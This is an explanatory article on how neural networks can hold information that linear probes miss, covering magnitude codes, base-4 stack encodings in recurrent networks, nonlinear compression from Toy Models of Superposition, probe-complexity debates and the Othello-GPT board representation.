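# Onion, magnitude-coded and interleaved representations: information that linear readout misses

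## What it means to read a feature linearly

Onion, magnitude-coded and interleaved representations are ways for an artificial neural network to hold information that a weighted sum of its internal numbers does not recover. A magnitude code stores information in the size of a value, for instance whether it is near zero or far from it. An interleaved encoding packs two or more values into one number, as coarse and fine digits. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes the onion representation, a magnitude code for whole sequences. These codes matter to interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, because most of its tools assume that each piece of information has its own direction and can miss information when that assumption fails.

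### Vectors, directions and probes

A network processes an input in layers or, if it is recurrent, in time steps. At each layer or step, it holds a list of numbers called the activation vector or hidden state. In a mid-sized language model, this list has a few thousand entries for every token (a word or piece of a word). A feature is a property of the input that this vector may represent, such as whether the text is a question or whether the second token is "b". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it.

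The vector is an arrow from the origin, in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Its norm is the arrow's length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its direction is where the arrow points, written as a vector of length one. The vector (3, 4) has norm 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and (6, 8) has the same direction but norm 10. Projecting a vector onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The result is how far the vector extends in that direction. A projection is therefore a weighted sum of the activations, with the direction's entries as the weights.

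A linear probe is a classifier that computes one such sum, adds a constant and compares the result with a threshold. For more than two classes, it computes one sum per class and turns the sums into probabilities with a softmax. The researcher records activation vectors for many inputs whose feature value is known, fits the probe's weights without changing the network, and measures accuracy on new inputs. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes misclassified 99% of validation images at the input and 31% at the last stage they measured.

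That improvement comes from a change in format, because each layer computes only from what earlier layers pass on and so cannot add information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a dump of raw bytes. The bytes contain more information, but a person in the lion's path can use only the picture. Similarly, a linear probe's accuracy measures how accessible a feature is to a very simple reader, so a feature can be present even if the probe misses it.

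A nonlinear probe is a small network that predicts the answer from the activations. It computes several weighted sums, passes each through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and combines the results. It can read formats that a linear probe cannot. It can also memorise its training labels, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns that a flexible probe's high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network being studied.

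### The linear representation hypothesis

The view that made linear tools standard has its best-known statement in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues. They call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ and the activation vector is the sum

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input. Their main argument for expecting this is economy. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, so the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. They accepted that a network with several layers could write and read a nonlinear code, but thought it would generally be inefficient. They also showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, on directions that are only nearly perpendicular, at the cost of some interference. This is superposition,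 and it is still a linear code.

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two claims behind the slogan "features are directions". The weak linear representation hypothesis is that some or many features are directions, and the strong one is that all of them are, or the vast majority. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because a long list of linear features is little evidence about the features that linear methods did not find.

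A clear counterexample counts against the strong form, but a defender of the weak form can always reply that the feature was not among the "some". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* and propose that any such claim should name the model, layer, feature and data. They counted 16 papers using the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Much of the work they classified uses the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

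The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* distinguishes three uses of the word "linear": parallel differences between word vectors (king minus queen, man minus woman), the success of a linear probe, and the existence of a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes one attribute of the output when added to the activations. Garg and colleagues prove that reading features linearly can take more dimensions than storing them linearly. Suppose at most $k$ of a network's features are active on any input. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to $k$ if the reader may be nonlinear, but roughly with $k^2$ if it must be linear. Adding a threshold to the linear reader barely helps. So a feature can have its own direction, as the hypothesis requires, and still be unreadable by a linear probe because too many other features interfere.

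### Dictionaries, swaps and normalisation

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features without labels, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of a feature that somebody has already thought of. The SAE's encoder computes a strength for each entry in a large dictionary by taking a weighted sum of the activation vector's components and applying ReLU or a similar cutoff, so that no strength is negative. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by multiplying each entry's direction by its strength and adding the results. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the use of many entries at once, so that a few entries account for each vector. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate an entry to guess what it stands for. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the method descends from decades of work on sparse coding and had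 been applied to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies on language alone. The usual design relies on linearity in both the encoder's weighted sums and the decoder's adding of directions.

Probes and dictionaries can find information in a network, but they don't show that the network uses it. Researchers test this with the interchange intervention, which is central to the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) of when a network implements an algorithm. They run the network on a base input and a source input, then repeat the base run with part of its hidden state replaced by the value from the source run. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we guess that a certain part of its state holds the sum of the first two. If the base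 input is 1 + 2 + 3, the source input is 4 + 5 + 6, and the guess is right, the swap should make the network output 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that this part does not hold the sum, or that nothing later depends on it. Researchers must also choose how to divide the state into parts, and they commonly use a set of directions, which reintroduces the linear assumption.

Layer normalisation is part of the network itself, and it affects codes that use size because it discards a vector's overall length. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, is a stack of blocks that each add their output to a running vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that modern versions rescale this vector before each block reads it. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir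 and Anumanchipalli, 2024) breaks the rescaling into three steps: remove the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), which subtracts the mean of the entries; rescale the remainder to length one; and multiply by the square root of the number of entries. A learned scale and shift follow. Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the first step. In Llama-3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, every vector comes out of the rescaling with length 64, whatever its original length. The learned scale and shift cannot restore that length, because they are the same for all inputs. Under RMSNorm, a block therefore receives the same input for (3, 4) as for (6, 8).

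### Two features on one axis

Linear readout can miss a feature even when the activation is a single number. Suppose a network's activation $x$ is −3, −1, 1 or 3, equally often. Feature A is whether $x$ is positive. Feature B is whether $x$ is far from zero (−3 or 3) rather than near it (−1 or 1). The features are independent, since each combination occurs equally often, and $x$ determines both. The table gives the output of the least-squares line fitted to each feature, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0.

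| $x$ | A: positive? | B: far from zero? | Line fitted to A | Line fitted to B | $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 9 |

The fitted line for A is $0.5 + 0.2x$, and a threshold at 0.5 classifies all four points correctly. The line for B has slope zero because the contributions from 3 and −3 cancel, as do those from 1 and −1, so the fit outputs 0.5 everywhere. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a two-class probe, also gives $x$ zero weight and outputs 0.5 everywhere. Setting a threshold on $x$ by hand at 2 gets three of the four points right, but no single threshold gets all four. B can be read correctly by squaring $x$ and putting a threshold at 5. A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can also read B by computing ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$) and adding them to get the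 distance from zero.

The other tools also have trouble with B. No single steering vector switches B on, because moving from near to far means adding 2 to 1 but subtracting 2 from −1. Adding 2 to −1 gives 1, which flips A and leaves B unchanged. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild all four points from two dictionary entries, +1 and −1, with strength 1 or 3. Someone who notes only which entry is active recovers A but loses B, which is encoded in the strength.

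Whether a magnitude code is linearly readable can depend on whether the probe sits before or after normalisation. If $x$ were the whole vector, RMSNorm would map both −3 and −1 to −1 and erase B. If the vector also has a second entry that is always 1, RMSNorm maps (3, 1) to about (1.34, 0.45) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. It does the same on the negative side, with the first entry's sign reversed. The second entry is then about 0.45 for far points and 1 for near ones, so a threshold on that entry reads B.

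A linear map can isolate the plane that holds a circular feature, just as it can isolate the subspace of other multidimensional features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in a ring in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) find that the days behave more like seven separate states than a continuous circle. A linear probe can distinguish seven points on a circle with one weighted sum per day, but no linear map can separate A and B, because they share a single axis.

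### What a failed probe can mean

Early probing work tended to treat a probe's failure as evidence that the information was absent. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema as saying that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Absence is one possible explanation. If the activation in the example took only the values −1 and 1 regardless of B, no reader of any kind could recover B.

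The example as it stands shows another possibility, that the information is present in a format the probe cannot read. The linear probe scores at chance in both cases.

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong feature. Suppose a network stores A and B on two separate directions, and someone trains a linear probe for "A and B have the same value". The probe fails even though the network represents both A and B linearly. Something similar happened with a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones scored 62–75%, while probes trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%.

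There is no sharp distinction between a format that a linear readout can't read and a poor choice of feature to look for. In the one-axis example, we could call the signed number $x$ the feature, and the representation would then be linear. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that linearity "depends on what you consider to be the features". But if the network's later computation treats sign and distance as separate variables, an account that mentions only $x$ leaves that out.

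A nonlinear probe is the obvious way to test whether information is absent or is present in a format that a linear readout misses, though its results can mislead. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 combinations of language model and task, using vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In 61 combinations, the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to intermediate activations, recovered the answer. A rescaled version of the lens recovered one more, and a small nonlinear probe another five. No decoder recovered the answer in the last five, even though steering worked there. I would not count the five that only the nonlinear probe could read as established nonlinear codes, because both simpler readouts go through the output layer, and a freely trained linear probe might have found the answer along directions that the output layer ignores.

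The same experiments also show that a nonlinear probe can score well by memorising, so a high score alone doesn't show that it has found a feature. On a task about the colours of objects, the probe placed the right answer among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time across six models. It scored 88–99% on a control task that a probe can solve only by memorising.

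## 1991 to 2022: packing several values into one number

A single activation can hold far more than the two yes-or-no features of the one-axis example. In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed how a recurrent network can store a bit string of any length in one number and still compute with it. They used this to prove that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.

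### A stack in one activation

The first version of the proof, in *Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991), used a unary code that made the simulation exponentially slower than the machine it copied. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) removed the slowdown with a base 4 code. By Siegelmann and Sontag's count, a network of 1,058 units is enough to run any program.

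They began by replacing the tape with two stacks, one for the symbols to the left of the machine's reading head and one for those to the right. A stack is a list that gives access only to its top item: a program can read that item, remove it (pop) or put a new one above it (push). One unit holds each stack. If the bits from the top down are $b_1, b_2, \dots$, its activation is

$$q = \sum_i \frac{2b_i + 1}{4^i}$$

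so that a 0 becomes the base-4 digit 1, a 1 becomes the digit 3, and an empty stack is zero. The stack 1, 0 gives $q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125$. The units apply a function $\sigma$ that turns negative numbers into 0, turns numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest alone. Every stack operation then takes a weighted sum, in some cases followed by $\sigma$.

| Operation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
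| Read the top bit | $\sigma(4q - 2)$ | $q = 0.8125$ gives $\sigma(1.25) = 1$ |
| Pop a top bit $b$ | $4q - 2b - 1$ | $3.25 - 2 - 1 = 0.25$, the stack holding only 0 |
| Push a bit $b$ | $q/4 + (2b + 1)/4$ | pushing 1 onto 0.25 gives 0.8125 again |
| Test for an empty stack | $\sigma(4q)$ | 0 if empty, otherwise 1 |

Siegelmann and Sontag noted that ordinary binary digits would not allow such simple operations. In binary, 0.1000 and 0.0111 differ in their first digit but are close together, and such pairs get closer as the strings get longer, so reading the first digit takes an ever sharper threshold. The base-4 code leaves a gap between stacks with a 0 on top, which lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and stacks with a 1 on top, which lie between 0.75 and 1, so a unit of fixed steepness can tell them apart however deep the stack is.

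The gap helps only with the top bit. The two-bit stacks 00, 01, 10 and 11 are encoded as 0.3125, 0.4375, 0.8125 and 0.9375. A threshold at 0.6 reads the first bit perfectly, but the second bit alternates along the axis, so no single threshold reads it correctly for more than three of the four stacks. The network reaches the second bit by popping the first, which rescales the remainder to the whole range. Each bit contributes a fixed amount to $q$, so encoding a stack of known depth is linear and only decoding has to be nonlinear.

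The network must also pop on some steps and leave the stack alone on others. The obvious way to do this is to multiply the stack value by a control signal, and the computer scientist Jordan Pollack had conjectured that networks need such multiplications to be universal. Siegelmann and Sontag did it with sums. With $c = 1$ for "pop" and $c = 0$ for "do nothing", the new value is

$$\sigma\big[\sigma(4q - 2b + 3c - 4) + \sigma(q - c)\big]$$

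For a stack value of 0.8125, setting $c = 1$ makes the first inner term 0.25 and the second negative, so $\sigma$ sets the second to zero. With $c = 0$, the first term is −2.75, which $\sigma$ sets to zero, and the second is the unchanged stack value, 0.8125.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements this construction as a package that converts the description of a Turing machine into a network that simulates it. One example network checks whether parentheses balance, keeping the unread input in one stack and the unmatched opening parentheses in the other. The package doesn't train the network, so it remains open whether a network would ever learn such a code from examples.

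### Counters and fractals that networks learned

Several groups studied that question in the 1990s, mostly with languages that require counting. The simplest consists of strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's. A network that predicts the next symbol has to remember $n$ to know when the b's will end.

A network could keep track of unmatched parentheses by rescaling one number. *Fractal Encoding of Context Free Grammars in Connectionist Networks* (Tabor, 2000) describes a device of this kind that Pollack designed by hand in 1991. A unit's value starts at 1, halves at every left parenthesis and doubles at every right one. The value is 1/8 after three unmatched left parentheses and returns to 1 once every parenthesis is matched.

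Networks learned a similar encoding through training. *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report from the University of California, San Diego, describes recurrent networks with only two hidden units, trained on strings up to $n = 11$. In the better networks, each a moves the state closer to a fixed point, where further a's would leave it unchanged. The first b moves the state near a second fixed point, and each further b moves it away. When the state crosses a certain line, the network predicts the end of the string. The state's distance from the fixed point therefore encodes the count, because more a's bring the state closer, and it then takes more b's to reach the line.

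For this to work, the stretching has to undo the shrinking. The table gives the factors by which one symbol shrinks or stretches the distance in four networks, estimated from a linear approximation near the fixed points. In a perfect counter, the two factors would multiply to 1.

| Network | Factor per a | Factor per b | Product | Largest $n$ learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 | 8 |
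| 2 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 7 |
| 4 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 | 25 |

Networks 2 and 4 come close to 1, and they are also the two that handled longer strings than any in the training set. Network 2 even predicted the end of some strings with a's and b's in nested order, such as aabaabbb, though it had never seen one in training. (Network 1 had no point that the b's push away from, so its second factor is only a rough equivalent.)

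Because the factors are negative, the state jumps to the other side of the fixed point at every step. Along that axis, the side shows whether $n$ is odd or even and the distance shows how large $n$ is, much like features A and B in the one-axis example. A single threshold there could read whether $n$ is odd, but not whether it is greater than 5. At a factor of 0.7095 per symbol, sixteen a's reduce the distance to about 0.4% of its starting value, so small errors in the weights or in rounding eventually spoil the count.

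Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) gave a full account of this mechanism in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*. Counting alone is not enough for palindromes, because the second half of the string depends on which symbols came before. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, Rodriguez and Wiles (1997) trained a network on a simple palindrome language, and it learned to count in a way that depended on the symbol.

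Remembering any sequence of a's and b's in order is harder for a network, because the number of possible sequences doubles with each added symbol. Tabor's 2000 paper gives a code for this that uses one dimension for each symbol in the alphabet. The state starts at the centre of a square (or a cube, for three symbols), and pushing a symbol moves it halfway towards that symbol's corner. The reachable states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The branch the state is on gives the latest symbol, the smaller branch within it gives the one before, and so on. As in the base-4 code, the most recent symbol is the coarsest digit.

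That paper left learning aside. Three years later, in *Learning Exponential State-Growth Languages by Hill Climbing*, Tabor (2003) trained small networks on two languages that require this kind of memory. He tried a small change to each weight in turn, kept whichever single change reduced the error most, and repeated. Nine of 15 networks learned the first language's training set perfectly, and 11 of 15 learned the second's. The successful networks made very few errors on sentences longer than those in training. For the first language, the longer sentences had 12 to 15 words, and the training sentences had at most nine.

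Tabor also plotted the states of a typical network during training. After 1,000 iterations, the states that followed the symbol "a" overlapped with those that followed "b". By 10,000 iterations, the states had formed a bounded fractal whose branches were moving apart. The branches no longer overlapped when training ended, after about 51,000 iterations. The remaining errors came from pops that did not exactly reverse the pushes.

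The design of these networks helped them learn a nested code. Their hidden units were linear, which makes it easy for one operation to undo another, and a layer of bell-shaped units could recognise the branches. The result shows that training can produce a nested code in a network built to hold one, but it does not show that standard networks tend to develop one. The evidence for standard networks mostly concerned counting. *Fractal Analysis Illuminates the Form of Connectionist Structural Gradualness* (2013) acknowledges this limitation and examines a standard recurrent network alongside Tabor's design on languages with mirror-image structure.

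### The limits of finite precision

Storing a stack of unlimited depth in one number requires unlimited digits. In Bates's comparison of constructions, the precision of Siegelmann and Sontag's network grows in proportion to the memory the simulated machine uses. The library's other architecture, a transformer, needs only fixed precision because it adds a new vector at every step and uses attention to look up what it wrote earlier.

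Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, estimated that a network can push roughly 15 zeros onto the base-4 stack before it reaches the limit of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The true limit is slightly lower, at 12, because that format keeps 24 significant binary digits and each stored bit takes two of them. Weiss and colleagues added that backpropagation is unlikely to find solutions that depend on careful mathematical construction. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) repeats both objections.

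A simple recurrent network that stores its values with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many states. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that such networks recognise exactly the same languages as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed list of states and no other memory. The proof does not show how the networks arrange their states, which may still lie on one axis as coarse and fine digits.

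Weiss and colleagues also compared two recurrent designs that use learned gates to control what the state keeps, the LSTM and the GRU. An LSTM can add 1 to a memory cell at each a and subtract 1 at each b, and the cell's value has no upper limit. A GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, so it cannot count this way. The researchers trained ten-dimensional networks of both kinds to recognize strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to $n = 256$, while the GRU began to accept strings with one b too many once $n$ passed 38. On 1,000 test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%.

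The LSTM's counter is a linear code, because the count is simply the value in one memory cell. A network with room for a code like that has little reason to fold its count into ever smaller distances. For the GRU, Weiss and colleagues mention in a footnote that it could count by dividing one dimension by a constant at every symbol. It could not reverse this by multiplying, since its gates only shrink the old state, so counting back down would need a second counter. (The onion representation that Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 was also in GRUs, and it also relies on scale.)

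The precision objection rules out unlimited memory in a single unit, but it is a weak objection to packing two or three values together, because three values with eight levels each need only nine bits.

### Two values in one number

The best-known modern example packs just two values. It comes from an appendix on "nonlinear compression" in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage and colleagues consider what a network might do if it did not give each feature its own direction. They cite none of the work on stacks and counters. Suppose a network must pass on two numbers $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1, but has only one number $t$ to carry them. It can choose a whole number $Z$ and set

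$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}$$

where $\lfloor Zx \rfloor$ is $Zx$ rounded down. This cuts the range of $t$ into $Z$ equal segments. The segment shows roughly how large $x$ is, and the position within the segment gives $y$.

If $x = 0.7$, $y = 0.4$ and $Z = 3$, then $Zx = 2.1$, which rounds down to 2, and $t = 2.4/3 = 0.8$. Decoding multiplies $t$ by 3 to get 2.4. The fractional part, 0.4, is exactly $y$. The whole part, 2, places $x$ only within the top third, between 0.667 and 1, so the natural estimate is the midpoint, 0.833.

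A linear readout gets nearly the opposite result. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let $D = \lfloor Zx \rfloor$, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $Z - 1$. Then $t = (D + y)/Z$ is also uniform between 0 and 1, so $t$, $x$ and $y$ all have variance 1/12.

For $y$, only the second term of $t$ matters, because $D$ is independent of $y$. The covariance of $t$ and $y$ is $\frac{1}{Z} \cdot \frac{1}{12}$, and dividing by the common variance gives the correlation:

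$$\text{corr}(t, y) = \frac{1}{Z}$$

For $x$, write $x = (D + r)/Z$, where $r$ is the part lost in rounding. It is independent of both $D$ and $y$, so $t$ and $x$ share only $D/Z$. The variance of $D$ is $(Z^2 - 1)/12$, which makes the covariance $(Z^2 - 1)/(12Z^2)$ and the correlation

$$\text{corr}(t, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{Z^2}$$

With $Z = 3$, the correlations are 0.89 for $x$ and 0.33 for $y$. The best straight line explains a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation, which is 79% for $x$ and 11% for $y$. In the worked example, the fitted lines estimate $x$ as 0.77 and $y$ as 0.6, while the true values are 0.7 and 0.4. With $Z = 10$, a linear readout recovers 98% of the variance in $x$ and 1% of that in $y$. A researcher who fitted only linear probes would conclude that this number represents $x$ and almost nothing else, although anyone with the decoding rule can read $y$ from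 it perfectly.

A network built from weighted sums and ReLUs can't round down exactly, because it computes only continuous functions and rounding down produces jumps. For example, $\lfloor 3x \rfloor$ jumps from 0 to 1 when $x$ reaches 1/3. Elhage and colleagues replace each jump with a steep linear ramp of some small width. Two ReLU units can produce one ramp, with the first starting the rise and the second cancelling it at the top. Ramps also replace the jumps in decoding.

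The ramps cause errors for values of $x$ that fall on them. Halfway up the first ramp, the network computes 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. If $y$ is 0.7, then $t = 1.2/3 = 0.4$, and the decoder reads a whole part of 1 and a $y$ of 0.2. With $Z = 3$ and ramps 0.1 wide, the ramps cover about a fifth of all values of $x$.

The scheme can tolerate that because linear compression has such a large error here. A linear code with one number can keep $x$ and discard $y$, or store their average. In both cases the squared errors for $x$ and $y$ add up to 1/12 on average. With perfect jumps, the nonlinear code's only error comes from rounding $x$ and averages $1/(12Z^2)$, one ninth as much when $Z = 3$. Elhage and colleagues computed the error for ramps of different widths and found that the nonlinear code still beat both linear options with ramps as wide as 0.1 and $Z$ as small as 3.

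### Why large models might not do this

Even so, Elhage and colleagues thought that models were unlikely to use such codes widely, for three reasons. The first, which follows from their argument that linear codes are efficient, is that a model would have to unpack the values before doing much with them. Packing would help only by saving space while a transformer's running vector carries information across many layers. This reason applies less to the recurrent networks of the 1990s, whose small state had to carry everything from one step to the next. The stack machine also never unpacks its whole memory, because each step needs only the top bit.

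They also expected these codes to be hard to learn, because gradient descent would have to approximate the jumps closely and make the unpacking match the packing. The earlier experiments partly support this. Tabor's networks made their errors in matching the two operations, and the two San Diego networks whose factors did not match failed even on some strings of training length. But other networks of both kinds learned to match the operations closely without hand-set weights.

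The third reason is that the scheme needs many neurons. Elhage and colleagues estimated that it takes 12 ReLU neurons for each of the $Z$ segments, counting both packing and unpacking, so it needs 36 neurons before it beats linear compression. They noted that their comparison is also biased towards the nonlinear code, because it uses a single dimension and values that are always present. Superposition works best with many dimensions and features that are rarely active. They suspected that large models tend to use superposition for this reason, but called this an intuition and allowed that nonlinear compression might remain competitive at scale.

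If a model did use such a code, they did not expect it to be a fundamental obstacle to interpretability. Researchers could treat the axis that carries $t$ as an ordinary direction and work out the packing and unpacking as they would any other part of the network. The exception would be a model that did complex computation on the packed values, which they thought unlikely. They listed the matter among their open questions and suggested training deep autoencoders, with several layers on each side of a very narrow middle, on random uncorrelated data and examining the codes the autoencoders develop.

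## 2018 to 2023: how powerful a probe may be, and the Othello board

A researcher who suspects a nonlinear code needs a nonlinear probe to find it. From about 2018, language model researchers disagreed about what such a probe's success proves. Some favoured probes with hidden layers, because a network might store useful properties nonlinearly. Others wanted the simplest probe possible, because a network's state usually preserves most of its input, and a powerful enough probe could recover that input and compute a feature that the network never computed.

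### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do on its own. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe reads a word's activation vector and picks one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because grammar doesn't help predict these tags, the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

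They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model:

| Probe | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control, so the 0.1-point gain is no evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech nonlinearly. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%. But the probe with the hidden layer also scored 93.0% on the matching control task, so the 3.3-point gain is hard to interpret.

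Control tasks use random word labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. A probe can also compute a property itself by combining features that the network stores separately. Control tasks do not test for this, which matters for nonlinear codes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the control itself. The random label depends only on the word, and the activation vector contains the word's identity, so a high control score need not come from the probe alone.

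Researchers still use the method, but they have to design the control around the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state will recover an answer. Success varies with the state's position in the chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

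### Probing as measuring information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy: use the best-performing probe available, however complex. They treated probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits that an activation vector $R$ reveals about a feature $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

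Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss is always at least as large. Subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound.

Feature B in the one-axis example (whether $x$ is far from zero) carries one bit. The linear probe outputs 0.5 everywhere, so its loss is one bit and it gives a true but useless lower bound of zero on the information. A nonlinear probe with almost no loss gives a lower bound close to the correct value of one bit.

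On this view, asking whether the representation encodes a feature or the probe merely learned the task is a "false dichotomy". Pimentel and colleagues also prove that, by the same reasoning, the language model BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the raw text does. The proof assumes that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context, so its vectors for a sentence identify that sentence. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a network that has parsed a sentence from one that has only copied it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

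*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who has the activation vectors, including the bits needed to learn the probe. A feature that only a complicated probe can read therefore takes more bits.

I think the two camps were mostly answering different questions: whether information is present, and how the network stores it.

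### A nonlinear probe with no extra parameters

One way round the dispute is to make a probe nonlinear without making it bigger. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, did this with an existing probe for grammar, which learns a matrix $B$ so that the distance between two transformed word vectors, $\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert$, matches the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. They replaced that distance with

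$$d_{ij}^2 = 2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which uses a radial-basis function (RBF) and has the same number of learned parameters. On multilingual BERT, the new probe recovered more of the tree's links in all six languages they tried, with gains from 2.6 percentage points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. Two other nonlinear versions did not improve consistently on the linear one. White and colleagues inferred that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly, perhaps in a form suited to its attention layers.

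That inference does not follow from the scores. The new distance grows whenever the old one does, so for any given $B$ the two probes rank all word pairs in the same order. The algorithm that builds the tree uses only this order, so putting the RBF probe's learned matrix into the linear probe would give the same trees and the same score. The gain must therefore come from a difference in training. White and colleagues note that the RBF version is less sensitive to distances between words far apart in the tree, which would help it get the direct links right. RBF training thus produced better linear maps than the original training did, but the result leaves open whether the syntax is nonlinear.

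### Othello-GPT

The best-known apparent case of a nonlinear code in a transformer came a year later, from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the current colours, which a list of past moves does not include.

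In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw each game only as a sequence of squares and learned to predict the next square. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on test games was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

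They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probe's error was at least 20.4% at every layer, while a probe with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the nonlinear probe's best error was 25.4%, barely better than the linear probe's 26.7%, so it is unlikely that the nonlinear probe was computing the whole board by itself.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations. They chose a square, ran gradient descent on the activation vector until the nonlinear probe classified that square differently, and repeated the edit at the later layers. They then compared the network's top $N$ predictions with the $N$ legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12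 on boards that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that it can't. They concluded that the representation appeared "nonlinear in an essential way".

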